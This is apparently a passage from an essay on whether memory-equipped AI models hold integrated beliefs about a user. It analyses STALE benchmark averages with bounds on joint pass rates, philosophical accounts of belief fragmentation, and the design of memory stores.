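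We can still learn something about the reader from a full-context score. These models process text in order, so what they compute for the March session can't depend on the June session. They can compare the two only while processing the June session or the question. Chao and colleagues' attention measurements suggest that they mostly do this at the question. If so, the model may have no settled view of where Ruth lives until somebody asks, and the wording of the request can influence which view it forms.

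Elga and Rayo consider a similar proposal about Jack, that he has no belief about 23-H until someone asks. They reply that something in his earlier state must explain why one question brings out the answer and another doesn't. For a full-context model, the explanation would be the stored text and how the model processes it.

### What the separate averages leave open

The third premise holds only if an assistant's answers about the same fact differ. STALE's published scores are averages over all scenarios for each kind of request, so they don't show in which scenarios an assistant passed all three kinds.

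Let *d*, *l* and *o* be the shares of scenarios in which a system passes the direct question, the loaded request and the open request. The share in which it passes all three lies between

max(0, *d* + *l* + *o* − 2) and min(*d*, *l*, *o*).

On same-attribute changes, Gemini 3.1 Pro passes 92% of direct questions, 30% of loaded requests and 71% of open ones. The share of scenarios in which it passes all three could be anywhere from zero to 30%. It can't be higher because Gemini can't pass all three more often than it passes the loaded requests. It could be zero because, per 100 scenarios, Gemini fails 8 direct questions, 70 loaded requests and 29 open ones, and those 107 failures are enough for every scenario to have at least one. If the results were independent, the share would be about 20%, but the averages don't show that they are.

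Two invented systems with Gemini's exact averages show how much this range can hide:

| Requests passed, out of 100 scenarios | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 30 | 0 |
| Direct and open | 41 | 63 |
| Direct and loaded | 0 | 22 |
| Loaded and open | 0 | 8 |
| Direct only | 21 | 7 |
| None | 8 | 0 |

In 71 scenarios, the first system follows the new fact in both its direct answer and its advice. In 41 of those, its only failure is accepting the false assumption in the remaining request, so it could well have one current view and be too compliant. The second system never handles all three requests correctly. Its direct answer and its advice get different verdicts in 37 scenarios, compared with 21 for the first system, so its beliefs look much less connected.

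The averages imply that Gemini answered the direct question correctly but failed the loaded request in at least 62% of same-attribute scenarios (92 − 30 = 62), and possibly in as many as 70%. The third premise therefore holds for these two kinds of request, but this is also the comparison that compliance could explain.

The averages also don't show whether CUPMem is more integrated than Gemini. CUPMem has the higher overall score, but it could have passed all three requests in anywhere from 1% to 32% of same-attribute scenarios. For spreading changes, its range is 7% to 43%, compared with 0% to 14% for Gemini. CUPMem's range overlaps with Gemini's in both cases.

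Chao and colleagues could fill this gap by publishing their judge's output for each scenario. The judge marks a scenario's three answers in a single call, so the output already records which ones passed. These results would show how often a system that recognizes a change also acts on it. It would be better to mark the answers separately as well, because one answer may affect the verdict on another when they are marked together.

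Passes and failures alone don't show whether an assistant's beliefs are integrated. Llama 3.3 70B passed so rarely that it must have failed all three requests in at least 90.5% of same-attribute scenarios. It may have relied on the old fact each time, in which case its beliefs would be integrated but outdated. Or it may have given vague answers or said that it didn't know, which the judge also marks as failures. Recording whether each answer followed the new fact, the old one or neither would distinguish these cases.

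Some differences are also random, so testers need repeated runs to distinguish an unreliable system from a fragmented one. In a small test, Chao and colleagues repeated the same calls five times on 20 scenarios of each type, and the overall scores had standard deviations of 1.7 to 4.7 points. Individual answers could vary more. Suppose two kinds of request get different verdicts in 37% of scenarios, but asking the same question twice also gives different verdicts in 10%. Then only about 27 points of the difference come from the kind of request.

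### A weak reader, a bad store or a sensible economy

Even if per-scenario results confirmed that an assistant's advice often follows facts it rejects when asked directly, there would be at least three possible explanations, each with different predictions.

| Explanation | What to change | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't make the connection | Use a stronger reader with the same records | Answers agree more often |
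| The store presents outdated facts as current | Give the same reader one current value | Answers agree more often |
| Checking everything isn't worth the effort | Raise the cost of a mistake, with the same reader and records | Answers agree more often where mistakes matter |

There is good evidence that the models themselves limit performance. On STALE, the larger Qwen3.5 model scored more than twice as high as the smaller one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher still. All three read the history directly, so the design of a memory store can't explain the difference. The gains varied by type of question, though. On same-attribute changes, the smaller Qwen model passed one loaded request for every 36 direct questions it got right. The larger one passed about one for every 19, and Gemini one for every three. A model may get much better at recognizing changes before it gets much better at challenging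 false assumptions.

The design of the store also matters. CUPMem greatly raised GPT-4o mini's score on STALE without changing the reader. *Fortunate Recall* reports that questions passed 75.8% of the time when the retrieved records contained no outdated facts and 6.0% of the time when they contained some. Outdated facts appeared in 27% of Mem0's retrieved sets and 8% of those from one version of the paper's own system. If the pass rates apply to both systems, that difference alone would give the paper's system a lead of (0.27 − 0.08) × (75.8 − 6.0), or 13.3 points, close to the 12 points observed.

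Those figures come from the paper's own benchmark, and the questions that attract outdated records may be harder for other reasons. The benchmark's pass rate also doesn't measure final answers. The main system passed 76.9% of the questions, but a model using its records answered only 31.2% correctly. If passing partly depends on having no outdated facts in the retrieved records, some of the gap in pass rates is built into the measure. The substitution experiment with four-sentence inputs gives cleaner evidence because it changed only one sentence. It supports both explanations, since the outdated sentence hurt the smaller reader much more than the larger one.

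Better storage also leaves part of the problem unsolved. CUPMem still failed about two thirds of open requests on same-attribute changes. Strict judging may explain some of these failures, but even when a store holds one current view, the model reading it can fail to apply that view when it gives advice.

Some fragmentation may be sensible. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Rayo and Elga develop a theory in which a thinker chooses what to attend to next by its expected benefit. On their account, rational people often need to think in ways that make their beliefs more unified, but they don't have to work out everything that follows from them. By this standard, Ruth's assistant can reasonably leave hundreds of facts unchecked when she mentions her move, as long as it checks the relevant ones when she asks for a dentist.

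Keeping beliefs separate may also limit the damage from mistakes. Elga and Rayo report Egan's suggestion that creatures like us may need fragmentation because our senses are fallible but produce beliefs immediately. A memory system faces a similar problem when it extracts facts from passing remarks. If it wrongly recorded Ruth's holiday in Austin as a move and updated everything at once, it could overwrite correct records of her dentist, time zone and commute.

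This is a good reason not to trace every consequence straight away, but it doesn't excuse a wrong answer to a request that depends on the fact. STALE also provides no evidence that the models save effort sensibly, because it doesn't compare the same kind of change at low and high stakes. Models that save effort sensibly should check a penicillin allergy more carefully than a preference for tea. If they make the same errors in both cases, they aren't adjusting their effort to the stakes.

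### Whether memory pulls beliefs together

An assistant without memory has no lasting beliefs about where Ruth lives, so they can't conflict. Memory makes conflict possible, but it also gives the system a chance to notice it. Lewis could hold his inconsistent beliefs about Princeton as long as no situation brought all three to mind at once. A memory store can help expose such conflicts by placing a record from March beside one from June, even if Ruth would never have mentioned both in the same conversation.

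Strong reader models nearly always choose the newer value on LongMemEval when their context includes the sessions with both values and the question names the fact. ChatGPT's background process could in principle resolve a conflict before anyone asks about it.

But putting records side by side doesn't guarantee that a system will compare them. LightMem often retrieved the outdated entry when the new evidence arrived, but hardly ever identified it as needing an update. Later, it retrieved both old and new evidence for about 71% of direct and loaded requests and 52% of open ones, but most of its answers to the loaded and open requests were still wrong.

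A store that only adds records tends to accumulate both the old and new versions of a fact. Tanguturi gives the example of one record that Mia is the user's partner and another that they have broken up. A search for the user's relationship returns both, and nothing marks the first as past. The assistant may then give worse advice than it did before the break-up, even though the store contains more information.

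On current evidence, memory connects an assistant's beliefs only when some part of the system compares the records and bases later answers on the result. It is still unclear whether this gets easier or harder over months of use. Each STALE scenario has a single change, but Chao and colleagues say real histories may include repeated updates, several linked changes and gradual drift with no clear turning point.

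A suitable test would give the same reader two stores built from one growing history, one that keeps every record as written and one that compares each new record with the old ones. After each simulated month, testers would make all three kinds of request about the same facts and count the scenarios in which every answer matched the current facts. They would also need to include facts that had not changed, so that a system couldn't do well by treating everything it had stored about Ruth as doubtful.
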